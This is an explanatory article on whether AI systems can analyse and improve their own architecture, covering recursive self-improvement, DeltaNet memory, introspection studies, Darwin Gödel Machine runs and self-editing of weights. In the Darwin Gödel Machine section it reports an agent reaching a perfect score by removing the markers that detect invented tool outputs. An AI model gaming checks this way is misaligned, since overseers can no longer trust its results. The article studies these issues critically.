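# Can an AI system analyse and improve its own architecture?

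## What does it mean for a system to improve its own architecture?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at making the next one. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine able to surpass every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass humans at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than itself, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

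Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but he declined to predict how its descendants would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His wording suggests a machine that works out why the current design falls short, but his argument would apply equally to one that tried thousands of variants and kept the best.

Some large artificial neural networks can write the code for other neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers in it. Its architecture is the plan, fixed before training, for which operations it contains and how they connect. An AI system that improved its own architecture would be changing this plan for the better. That is narrower than "improving itself", because a system could also change several other things about itself.

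### Four things a system could change

Training sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, and a large language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) has billions of them. A system can improve greatly through changes to its weights alone. DeepMind's program *AlphaZero* reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own play. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an analysis of routes to superhuman AI, points out that AlphaZero's underlying design stayed the same throughout.

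Architecture is different because a designer has to choose it before there are weights to train. For example, the designer might replace the formula a language model uses to draw information from earlier text. The old weights usually do not fit the new formula, so the designer has to train a new network to find out whether the change helped.

A system could also change its training code, the program that sets its weights, or its training data, the examples that program uses. In a method called STaR, a model writes out worked solutions to problems, and the training program adjusts the model's weights using the solutions that reached a correct answer. Agents (language models that run in a loop and can use tools) might also rewrite the training program. According to *NeoHorse-1* (2026), a benchmark called AI4AI-Bench tests whether agents can improve a training algorithm in a way that carries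 over to later training runs.

A scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) summarises one that improves itself, the Self-Taught Optimizer. This scaffold receives its own source code and a scoring function, prompts a language model for several improved versions of the code, and keeps the version with the highest score. The language model itself does not change.

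Scaffolds are the easiest of these to work on, since they consist of ordinary text and code that a model can edit, and much of the news about self-improving AI concerns them. One project, AIDE², ran on its own for eight days and found seven successive improvements to a research agent, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview from a Chinese technology outlet. The improvements concerned search strategy, memory and context handling, and none changed the architecture of the underlying model. Some systems also change the model's weights. *SIA* (2026) describes a loop that edits the scaffold until the gains level off and then moves on to the weights.

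Scaffolds are much easier to change than architecture, but a better architecture can produce a more capable model from the same amount of training, while a better scaffold gets more out of a given model. *From AGI to ASI* compares code and blueprints to genes. They affect how capable a system could become with ideal data and computing power, and how efficiently it turns the data and computing power it actually has into ability.

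### How a transformer reads, and what it costs

Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it. For example, in "Maria put the keys in the drawer and locked it", attention can add information from "drawer" to the vector for "it".

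Attention does this with three further vectors, which the network computes from each token using its weights. The key $k$ serves as a label by which later tokens can find this one. The value $v$ is the content it has to offer, and the query $q$ describes what the token needs from others. For token number $t$, the layer compares the query $q_t$ with the key of every token so far and returns a weighted average of the values:

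$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(k_j^\top q_t)}\, v_i$$

The expression $k_i^\top q_t$ is a dot product, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It is large when key and query point the same way. The exponential exaggerates the differences, so a good match gets most of the weight.

In attention, the first token needs one comparison, the hundredth needs a hundred, and a text of $L$ tokens needs $L(L+1)/2$ in total. That makes 500,500 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and 2,001,000 for one of 2,000. Doubling the length requires about four times as many comparisons, which is why attention is called quadratic in text length. The model must also store every past key and value while it produces text, so the storage it needs grows with each token.

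### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention is a family of designs that avoids both problems. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, set out the algebra. The exponential locks each key together with the query, so the network has to redo the sum for every new query. Replace $\exp(k_i^\top q_t)$ with the bare dot product $k_i^\top q_t$, drop the denominator (which can cause numerical trouble anyway), and the query can move outside the sum:

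$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The memory is the matrix $S_t$, which has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. With $d = 128$, it holds 16,384 numbers regardless of the text's length. Each new token adds one term, $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, and the network can then discard the token's key and value. The work per token stays constant, so twice the text takes twice the work.

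Plain linear attention adds new associations to its memory but never removes old ones. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ keys at right angles to one another, so once the text is longer than $d$ tokens, some keys must overlap, and retrieving one association also retrieves parts of others. As a result, linear-attention models have done worse than transformers at tasks that require looking up a specific item from earlier in the text.

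DeltaNet is a human-designed answer to this. Before it writes, it checks what the memory already returns for the new key and corrects only the error. The update, called the delta rule, is

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,(I - b\,k k^\top) + b\,v k^\top$$

Here $S_{t-1}$ is the memory before the new token and $S_t$ is the memory after it. The column vectors $k$ and $v$ are the new token's key and value, and $k^\top$ is the key written as a row, so $kk^\top$ and $vk^\top$ are $d \times d$ matrices. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. For each token, the network computes a number $b$ between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to write to the memory.

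Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Suppose the memory holds the value $(4, 2)$ under the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(1, 3)$ under the key $(0, 1)$. Each stored value is then a column of the matrix:

$$S_{t-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A new token arrives with key $k = (1, 0)$, value $v = (0, 6)$ and writing strength $b = 0.5$. The factor $I - b\,kk^\top$ halves the first column and leaves the other alone. The term $b\,vk^\top$ adds half of the new value to the first column:

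$$S_t = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1, 0)$ now retrieves $(2, 4)$, halfway between the old value and the new one. With $b = 1$ it would retrieve the new value, $(0, 6)$, and with $b = 0$ nothing would have changed. Plain linear attention would have added the new value to the old one and returned $(4, 8)$. The value under $(0, 1)$ is unchanged only because the two keys are at right angles. A key such as $(0.6, 0.8)$ would have changed both columns, so the delta rule reduces the crowding but doesn't eliminate it.

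Yang and colleagues show that DeltaNet's update is one step of gradient descent (moving a little in the direction that reduces an error) on the squared difference between what the memory returns for $k$ and the correct value, $v$. Plain linear attention corresponds to a different error measure, whose correction is the same size however wrong the memory is. This gives an intuitive explanation of why DeltaNet recalls better.

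DeltaNet's history also shows why an architecture shouldn't be judged by its formula alone. Schlag and co-workers had proposed it earlier, but their training method processed tokens one at a time, which uses modern hardware inefficiently. Yang and colleagues found an equivalent calculation that handles many tokens at once. This let them train a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and it outperformed two strong linear-time models, Mamba and GLA. Hybrids that mixed DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention outperformed their transformer baselines, the existing designs they were measured against. In experiments on machine-designed architectures, DeltaNet itself is usually the baseline.

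DeltaNet is a demanding baseline in one respect, because people are still improving it. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026), for instance, modifies DeltaNet's update. The training data of a language model that proposes a change to DeltaNet may well include similar proposals. People also designed DeltaNet partly by recombining existing ideas, putting an old learning rule from signal processing into a newer kind of layer, so a machine's use of borrowed parts does not settle whether it has discovered something.

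### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that AI can redesign itself may mean any of these:

1. A model designs some network.
2. A model designs a better network of its own kind.
3. The better design becomes the model's successor, and the successor designs better still.

Designing a network is no longer remarkable. Classical neural architecture search, an automated search among options that people define, does it without a language model. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) tried the simplest experiment he could think of. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed. It did so from that one request, and when he asked for improvements, it tried a range of them, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the one that built it, as one would expect with so little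 computing power. The experiment shows that a model can carry out the steps of building a network, but Conitzer notes that it does not establish that a model can introduce radically new ideas.

It is harder to show that a model has designed a better network of its own kind, which normally means another language model. Showing that the network is better requires a baseline trained with the same resources and a held-out test, meaning one that played no part in choosing or tuning the design. A typical result would be a change to the memory update that lets a small language model predict text more accurately than a DeltaNet of the same size.

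Only the claim about successors is recursive. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by three conditions: the system takes part in modifying itself, it keeps the modifications, and it uses the revised version for further work and further improvement. Thinking for longer about one question does not meet these conditions, because the model is the same afterwards. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stricter definition from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject, under which self-improvement must expand the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. The strictest version of the idea is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. Chinese researchers whose work appears in Live Science's *Could AI ever build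 itself?* describe the goal as "the last AI built by humans".

Most published work stops short of this, partly because of the cost. Researchers can train small networks cheaply and compare dozens of designs, but to test a successor they would have to train a full-sized model on the new design, set it to work on architecture research, and repeat. The companies that could afford this publish selectively, so the open literature may understate what they have done. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and judged that nearly all study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard.

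Improving a system's architecture does not necessarily make the system better at designing architectures. A network that stores long texts more efficiently may be no better at designing the next network. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that a change to one component does not necessarily improve a system's ability to do research. Testing for such an improvement requires what *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls a swap test, which gives the earlier and later improver the same starting system and budget, then compares what each produces. Of the 114 studies the paper examined, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure. Twenty-three of the 26 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points at a matched budget. The other claims may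 still be true, but their evidence cannot distinguish a better improver from an easier starting point or a larger budget.

Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu et al., 2026), similarly concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. It does not find reliably accelerating self-improvement in the literature.

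### Whose architecture is it?

In most architecture experiments, the designer and the network it designs are separate systems. A large general-purpose model inside a scaffold writes the code for a small network, perhaps a variant of DeltaNet, and the large model's own architecture doesn't change.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that what "self" refers to in self-improvement depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. On the strictest reading, the designer and the system it designs are the same individual. This can happen when a model changes its weights, as in Self-Rewriting, an experiment described in Huxiu's overview in which a model with 27 billion weights edited them directly. It can hardly ever happen with architecture, because a new architecture normally needs newly trained weights, and that means a new network.

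On a looser reading, the system making the improvement and the improved system need only belong to the same line. *From AGI to ASI* takes this view, using "self" in a structural sense to mean that the process of improvement refers back to itself, with no further philosophical implications. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a still looser reading, in which the thing that improves can be a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, and one AI rewriting itself is only a special case.

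The structural answer deals with the philosophical worry well enough, but not with the practical problem of deciding what counts as self-improvement. Conitzer took part in a working group on when recursive self-improvement might be acceptable, and its members soon found that they meant different things by the term. It was unclear whether it covers cases where people still do some of the steps and AI speeds up the rest, which Conitzer notes already seems to happen today, or cases where people only supply hardware and approve proposals. The answer also depends on what counts as the system. If it is the whole laboratory, any company that builds AI with the help of AI qualifies, but if it is a single network, almost nothing does. A claim of self-improvement therefore means little unless it specifies which system did the designing, which system changed, and what people contributed.

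People's contribution is easy to overlook when what they supply is the measure of improvement. Salvaggio stresses that something has to generate the signal that shows whether a system has improved. He quotes the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, which says that every improvement loop amounts to a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". If a model proposes a thousand architectures and scores them on a test that people wrote, it has automated the proposing, but people still decided what counts as better.

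### What the evidence has to answer

A rising score inside the loop is weak evidence that the design improved anything. The audit by Chen, Zhu and Zheng cites a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on a hidden test stayed flat. It also cites a robotics study in which every accepted change passed its tests, but the robot never completed the target task. Of the 90 studies in their sample that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% reported results on tasks that were not used in selection.

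A system can improve its architecture without understanding why the new design works, because a real improvement can come from luck or persistence. Conitzer remarks that researchers themselves sometimes stumble on a good idea by trying many things. DeltaNet is a fair example of what understanding would look like. Its designers could name the fault in the older memory, derive a correction from a stated error measure, and say which tasks should benefit. A model that could do the same before running the experiment would have shown much more understanding than one that explained the winning design afterwards.

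Has anyone independent confirmed the result? Even developers seldom check whether their own process works twice. Only 22% of those 90 studies tested the outcome of two or more complete reruns of the loop. Independent replication, in which other people repeat the experiment and compare the results, is a stricter test.

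## Can a model inspect itself and change what it finds?

The people who build a neural network know its architecture exactly, but they know much less about what its weights have learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to close this gap, notes that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A model that could look inside itself might find out why it fails at something, and might then be able to fix the cause.

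### Does a model know its own internals best?

A model has privileged access if it can learn something about its own workings more easily than an equally equipped outside observer could. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for privileged access in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training several models to explain the same target, Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights.

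A feature is a direction in a network's hidden states (its internal token vectors) that tends to respond to a particular kind of content. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", "city names" is a good description of it. Li and colleagues already had descriptions for a large collection of the target model's features. They fed a feature's vector into an explainer model as though it were a word in the prompt, and trained the explainer to produce the matching description.

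They then tested each explainer on 1,550 features unseen in training. A language model judged how closely the explainer's descriptions matched the reference descriptions. One harder test used the target's whole hidden states, and another used the differences between pairs of hidden states. In both, the score measured how well a description predicted which tokens would activate the vector. All scores are out of 100.

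| Explainer | Unseen features | Whole hidden states | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same model as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3 8B (another company's model) | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, vectors aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Lookup of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

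Llama 3.1 70B explained the target worse than the target explained itself, even though it is more capable and has almost nine times as many weights. On whole hidden states, it also did worse than the lookup, which repeats the description of the nearest feature in the training data. Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for self-explanation in two other tasks, which involved predicting how the target's output would change if someone altered a hidden state or deleted part of the input.

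However, the target's predecessor, Llama 3 8B, explained the target as well as the target did, even though its weights are different. The advantage seems to belong to a family of similar models, so it may not be specific to a model explaining itself.

The 70B model's disadvantage also seems to come partly from the need to convert vectors. Its vectors have a different length from the target's, so Li and colleagues used a matrix to convert one kind into the other. When they trained this matrix beforehand to align the two models' hidden states, the 70B model's score on unseen features rose from 63.9 to 74.1, close to the target's own. On whole hidden states, a gap of 16 points remained. The experiment can't show whether this gap exists because the target has some knowledge of itself that another model can't get, or because a single matrix converts the vectors too crudely.

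The ability also needed training. When Li and colleagues prompted the untrained target to define its own features, it scored 40.1, well below the lookup. Training changed the explainer's weights, so it is no longer quite the model it explains.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its reports about itself are more reliable than anything a third party could obtain with no more computation. They tested this with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The kind of sentence requested strongly influenced the answer. For example, asking for a crazy sentence pushed models towards reporting a high temperature. A model was also no better at judging its own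 temperature than another model that read the same text.

However, temperature is hard for a model to know, because it takes effect after the network has finished its calculation. Its only trace is in the text, which anybody can read. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has better access to its hidden states. Still, by Song's standard, the predecessor's score in Li's experiment weakens the case for privileged access, because a third party of the same size did equally well.

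Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access would not be enough for introspection. A language model uses its hidden states for everything it does, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Introspection in the strong sense requires a second representation that is about those states, such as "my answer came from a guess". Accurate self-reports alone can't establish that a model has one, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grew too long might often be right without any self-monitoring.

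Their experiments show that tests of self-inspection can easily mislead. In one earlier test, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own hidden states. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the labels as well from the input words alone. In another earlier test, by a researcher at Anthropic, Claude models sometimes detected when he had added the vector for a concept to their hidden states. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in that condition too, even when their instructions told them to distinguish the two cases. They seem to have detected something odd without being able to tell that someone had changed their internals.

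Li's feature experiment avoids the first of these problems because the explainer receives only a vector and has no text to guess from. The experiment does not show second-order self-knowledge, but a redesign may need only an accurate account of the fault, however that account was produced.

Even a perfect account of its own features would be more useful to a model for finding faults in its particular weights than in its architecture. The account would describe what training had put into the weights, and a strange pattern there might point to a fault in the design. But the crowded memory of plain linear attention, which DeltaNet was designed to fix, is visible in the formula. Every network built to that formula has the same fault, so a model could study it in a small test network or a published paper without inspecting itself.

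### From proofs to test scores

The oldest precise proposal for self-change asks for much more than a good description. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, set out in *Gödel Machines* (2007), starts with a program $p$, a utility function $u$ that measures how well the machine does over its lifetime, and axioms that describe its hardware, its environment and its own code. Part of the program searches for proofs. Before the machine replaces $p$ with a new program $p'$, it has to prove a statement of this form:

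$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{switch to } p' \text{ now}] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{keep } p \text{ and go on searching}]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. The proof searcher is part of the program, so the machine can rewrite it too.

Such proofs are out of reach for a language model. Nobody knows how to write axioms for an environment that contains people and their requests. Even for a narrow task, no theory predicts exactly what a change to a large network will do. One edit discussed below adds 0.5 to a setting in each of 48 layers. Proving that this improves the model's expected score at mathematics would require following its effect through billions of multiplications for every problem the model might face.

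Searching for proofs is no easier, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about $10^{170}$ strings of 100 symbols, and a useful proof would be far longer. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for this task leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine could miss good rewrites no matter how long it searched.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives up on proof and uses test scores instead. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It begins with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

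1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model reads the records of tasks that the parent failed and suggests a change.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the change, which produces a child.
4. The child takes a coding benchmark and, if it can still edit code, joins the archive.

A child with a lower score than its parent can stay, because a later agent may build something useful on it. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real faults from public software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, it had gained more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and it now wrote several solutions and chose among them.

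Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes to later ones, and this version improved less. This is some evidence for recursion, since the agents that had become better at coding also seem to have become better at modifying agents.

A test score is a weaker guarantee than a proof, partly because an agent can raise its score without getting better at the task. In one run, the goal was to stop agents from inventing the output of tools they had never used. A modified agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect invented outputs. The reported scores also came from the same benchmark used to select the agents, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of many noisy measurements.

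The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the scaffold, so the language model inside keeps its weights and its architecture.

### One model edits another

In November 2026 two groups reported that language models could edit a model's weights directly. The first report was a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. Takehi, Khattab and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5 0.8B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Astra could run Python code and test the small model on practice problems, but it did no training.

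The small model would repeat the same piece of reasoning over and over without reaching an answer. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026), in *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей*, reports that 93% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 weights there, about 0.016% of the total. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026).

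After the edit, the small model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Other measurements suggest that the model already had the mathematical ability but rarely finished its answers. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, so before the edit the model could hardly have scored well however much mathematics it knew. Its score on a test of following instructions also rose, from 21% to 62.3%, as one would expect if the edit had fixed a general failure to finish answers.

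Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself. Astra could not significantly improve Gemma's performance in mathematics. According to iXBT, this was because ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local fault that a small edit could remove. The result suggests that weight editing so far can't create new ability.

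The edited networks were also thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who led the survey mentioned earlier and had no part in this work, told the newspaper that Astra could probably make the edits only because its training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same. If he is right, Astra applied a known method to a new case. That is useful engineering, and Astra still had to find the right layers.

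### A model edits itself

Astra was repairing a much weaker model. Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported the Self-Rewriting experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model edits its own weights. Earlier systems had changed their own weights through training. In SEAL, for example, a model writes its own training data and instructions for the update, and ordinary training then makes the change (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, *Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025). Fan and colleagues instead had the model edit its weights without any training.

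The main model studied was Qwen3.5 27B, an open model. A session begins with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics. The model can then write Python code that reads and replaces its weights. It can also request up to 20 runs of the network per session, to read its hidden states or to compare the edited and original versions on the same problems. The software blocks the gradient calculations that training relies on.

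In the main version of the experiment, the software hid 300 practice problems from the model. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested it on 256 of these problems and reported the result, and the model then chose whether to submit the edit or withdraw. Fan and colleagues ran eight sessions this way. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in five. In three of those five, it had found nothing worth keeping, and in the other two, the test showed almost no gain.

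They tested the submitted edits on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem. The original model got 57.2% of its answers right. The gains below come from unrounded figures.

| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Held-out accuracy | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 linear-attention layers | 2.5 points | 57.8% | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Strongly reversed one direction in the output of layer 63 | 6.6 points | 61.3% | 4.0 points |
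| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 points | 63.8% | 6.6 points |

The first gain could easily be chance, but the other two are too large to be. Fan and colleagues put the plausible range for the largest gain at 5.0 to 8.1 points. The check poorly predicted how much an edit would help, since the edits from sessions 1 and 8 had the same result on it but very different results on the held-out problems.

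The best edit acts on a part of the network that is close to DeltaNet. Most of this model's layers use Gated DeltaNet, a successor that lets the memory fade. Its update multiplies the old memory by a number $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$S_t = a\,S_{t-1}\,(I - b\,kk^\top) + b\,vk^\top$$

The network computes $a = \exp(-A\ln(1 + e^{x+c}))$ for each token. Here $x$ depends on the token, while $A$ and the time-step bias $c$ are learned numbers. A larger $c$ makes the memory fade faster. If $A = 1$ and $x + c = -3$, then $a$ is about 0.95, and about 38% of an old entry remains after 20 such tokens if nothing overwrites it. Adding 0.5 to $c$ lowers $a$ to about 0.92, and about 21% remains.

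The model's explanation is that faster fading stops its long reasoning from getting stuck. This fits the results reasonably well, since the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. An answer that runs out while the model is still reasoning counts as wrong. Among the answers that finished, the figures imply that about 86% were right both before and after the edit, and the same is true of the edit from session 2, so there is no sign that the model became better at mathematics.

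As with the MIT result, the edit seems to have helped the model use ability it already had. A limit higher than 16,384 tokens might have had some of the same effect, but the comparison doesn't show how much. The gain is still useful, because the edited model gives more correct answers within the same limit.

Fan and colleagues correctly stress that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions, but the gains did not build on one another, because every session started from the original weights. The edits from sessions 2 and 8 were both made to the original model, and session 8's happened to be better. Three independent edits of different quality would come out in rising order one time in six by luck. Showing recursion would require the edited model to run the next session on itself, which Fan and colleagues leave for later work.

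People also supplied more of the method than the phrase "its own reasoning" suggests. In the opening message, they told the model how many of its answers had run out of tokens and how often its finished answers were correct, which was almost enough to diagnose the problem. They advised it to look at its failures first, find the components behind them and compare versions on the same problems. The software already included a function for weakening a chosen direction in a matrix. The model still had to choose the layers, the direction and the strength, and most of the edits it tried in an earlier session made it worse.

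The smaller models in the same family show that these choices were not trivial. Each had one session on its own weights, under an earlier version of the experiment without the final check:

- **2 billion weights:** Nine in ten of its attempts to run code failed. At one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights", and it never made an edit.
- **4 billion weights:** It added random noise to its weights and made other guesses. The edited version solved no problems in any of its 17 tests, but the model went on adding edits and withdrew them only at the end.
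- **9 billion weights:** It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, where no loss could show up. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The 27-billion-parameter model gained only 1.1 points under this earlier version, after withdrawing its edit in a first session. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears as models get larger. The pattern is striking, but one session per smaller model is weak evidence for the size at which the ability begins.

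A second experiment tested diagnosis more directly. Fan and colleagues copied the 27-billion-parameter model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, and the copy then solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupt. The undamaged model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one and found a ratio of 1,397 in the damaged matrix, against at most 162 elsewhere. It then capped the extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original.

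The model found the right matrix but misjudged how far the damage extended, and it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. When Fan and colleagues applied only its change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. The repair still improved accuracy on images, which the model had not used in the session. On six image benchmarks, the repaired copy got 70.2% right, compared with 7.3% for the damaged copy and 84.3% for the original. So the model had repaired a fault in the network rather than just tuning it to the practice problems.

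The model did not need privileged access to do this, because it read its weights and hidden states as tables of numbers, through tools that another model could have used just as well. Astra had already done much the same to a network other than its own. No reported session had a different model of similar ability work with the 27-billion-parameter model's weights, so it is unknown whether being the same model helped.

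The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and its evidence comes from one family of models and mostly from mathematics. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the outlet's automated newsroom, found no independent replication as of 26 November 2026, ten days after the preprint appeared. Ten days is too short for the lack of replication to count against the result. Other groups could check it cheaply, because the model is free to download and a session needs only a few hours on one graphics processor.

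### Why the architecture stays the same

Fan's rules allow the model to replace a matrix only with another of the same shape. This restriction is sensible because the rest of the network works only with that shape, but it also keeps the network's architecture fixed. An edit can switch a component off by setting its weights to zero, but it cannot add an operation that the architecture lacks. The 4-billion model tried something similar to switching components off when it cut the number of query heads (parallel sets of queries) in its linear-attention layers from 16 to 8, and it broke itself.

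The best edit made the memory fade faster, which was possible only because people had already put a fading factor, $a$, into the formula. The original DeltaNet has no $a$ to adjust, and changing the values of its existing weights would not create one. Gated DeltaNet had to change the formula and train new networks with it.

A weight edit could still suggest how to improve the architecture. If faster fading helps a model finish its reasoning, perhaps the next architecture should control fading differently. Or perhaps the fault came from this model's training, and a new network with the same formula would learn a better value for $c$ without an edit. Designers would have to train a new network to find out.

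## How does an AI system search for new architectures?

Nobody can tell from a formula how well a large network will work, so a search for a better architecture consists mostly of training runs. A program proposes a design, trains a network with it, measures the result and uses that to choose the next design. Researchers had automated this cycle years before language models could write useful code.

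### Choosing from a menu

Zoph and Le at Google set the pattern for classical neural architecture search in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They trained one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. To design an image classifier, the controller chose settings for each layer in order. The layers were convolutions, which slide small filters across an image, and the settings were the filters' height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 each) and the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). That makes 64 combinations for one layer and about $10^{27}$ for 15 layers.

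A program then built the network, trained it and calculated a reward $R$ from its accuracy on images kept out of its training. The controller learned from the reward:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{plan})$$

Here $\theta$ is the controller's weights, $\eta$ is a small step size, $b$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $P_\theta(\text{plan})$ is the probability the controller gave its plan. If $b$ is 0.80 and a plan earns 0.85, the update makes that plan more likely. A plan that earns 0.70 becomes less likely, and the update is twice as strong. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks this way, using up to 800 graphics processors at once. The best network roughly matched the best human designs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

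Evolutionary search uses random changes and selection instead of a controller. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that kept a population of trained networks. The program repeatedly picked two at random, deleted the less accurate one and copied the other with a random change, such as an extra layer or a new connection. It then trained the copy and added it to the population. The search began with networks too simple to be useful and ended with good ones.

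Both methods can choose only from options that people have defined. Zoph and Le's image controller could never have produced attention, because none of its options compares one part of the input with another. Well-chosen options also account for much of a search's success. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, drew designs at random and stopped training the poor ones early. On two standard tasks, this did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method of the time. If random choices work that well, most of the credit belongs to the people who defined the options.

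Some researchers had loosened this limit before language models began designing architectures. In *Primer* (2021), David So and colleagues used evolutionary search to edit a transformer's code at the level of basic mathematical operations, and found two small changes that made training more efficient. But a random edit usually breaks a program, so this kind of search wastes many attempts.

### Writing the architecture as code

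A language model can write the new architecture as a program, using any operation it can express in code, including ones that nobody listed in advance. Because the model was trained on a lot of machine-learning code and many papers, its proposals usually make some sense. It can also use a report of what went wrong in the previous attempt.

Freely written code can also fail in ways that a menu prevents. It may crash or run far too slowly. A new layer may also accidentally give the network access to the next token, which the network is supposed to predict. The network then gets an excellent score in training but is useless for writing text, because the next token does not exist yet.

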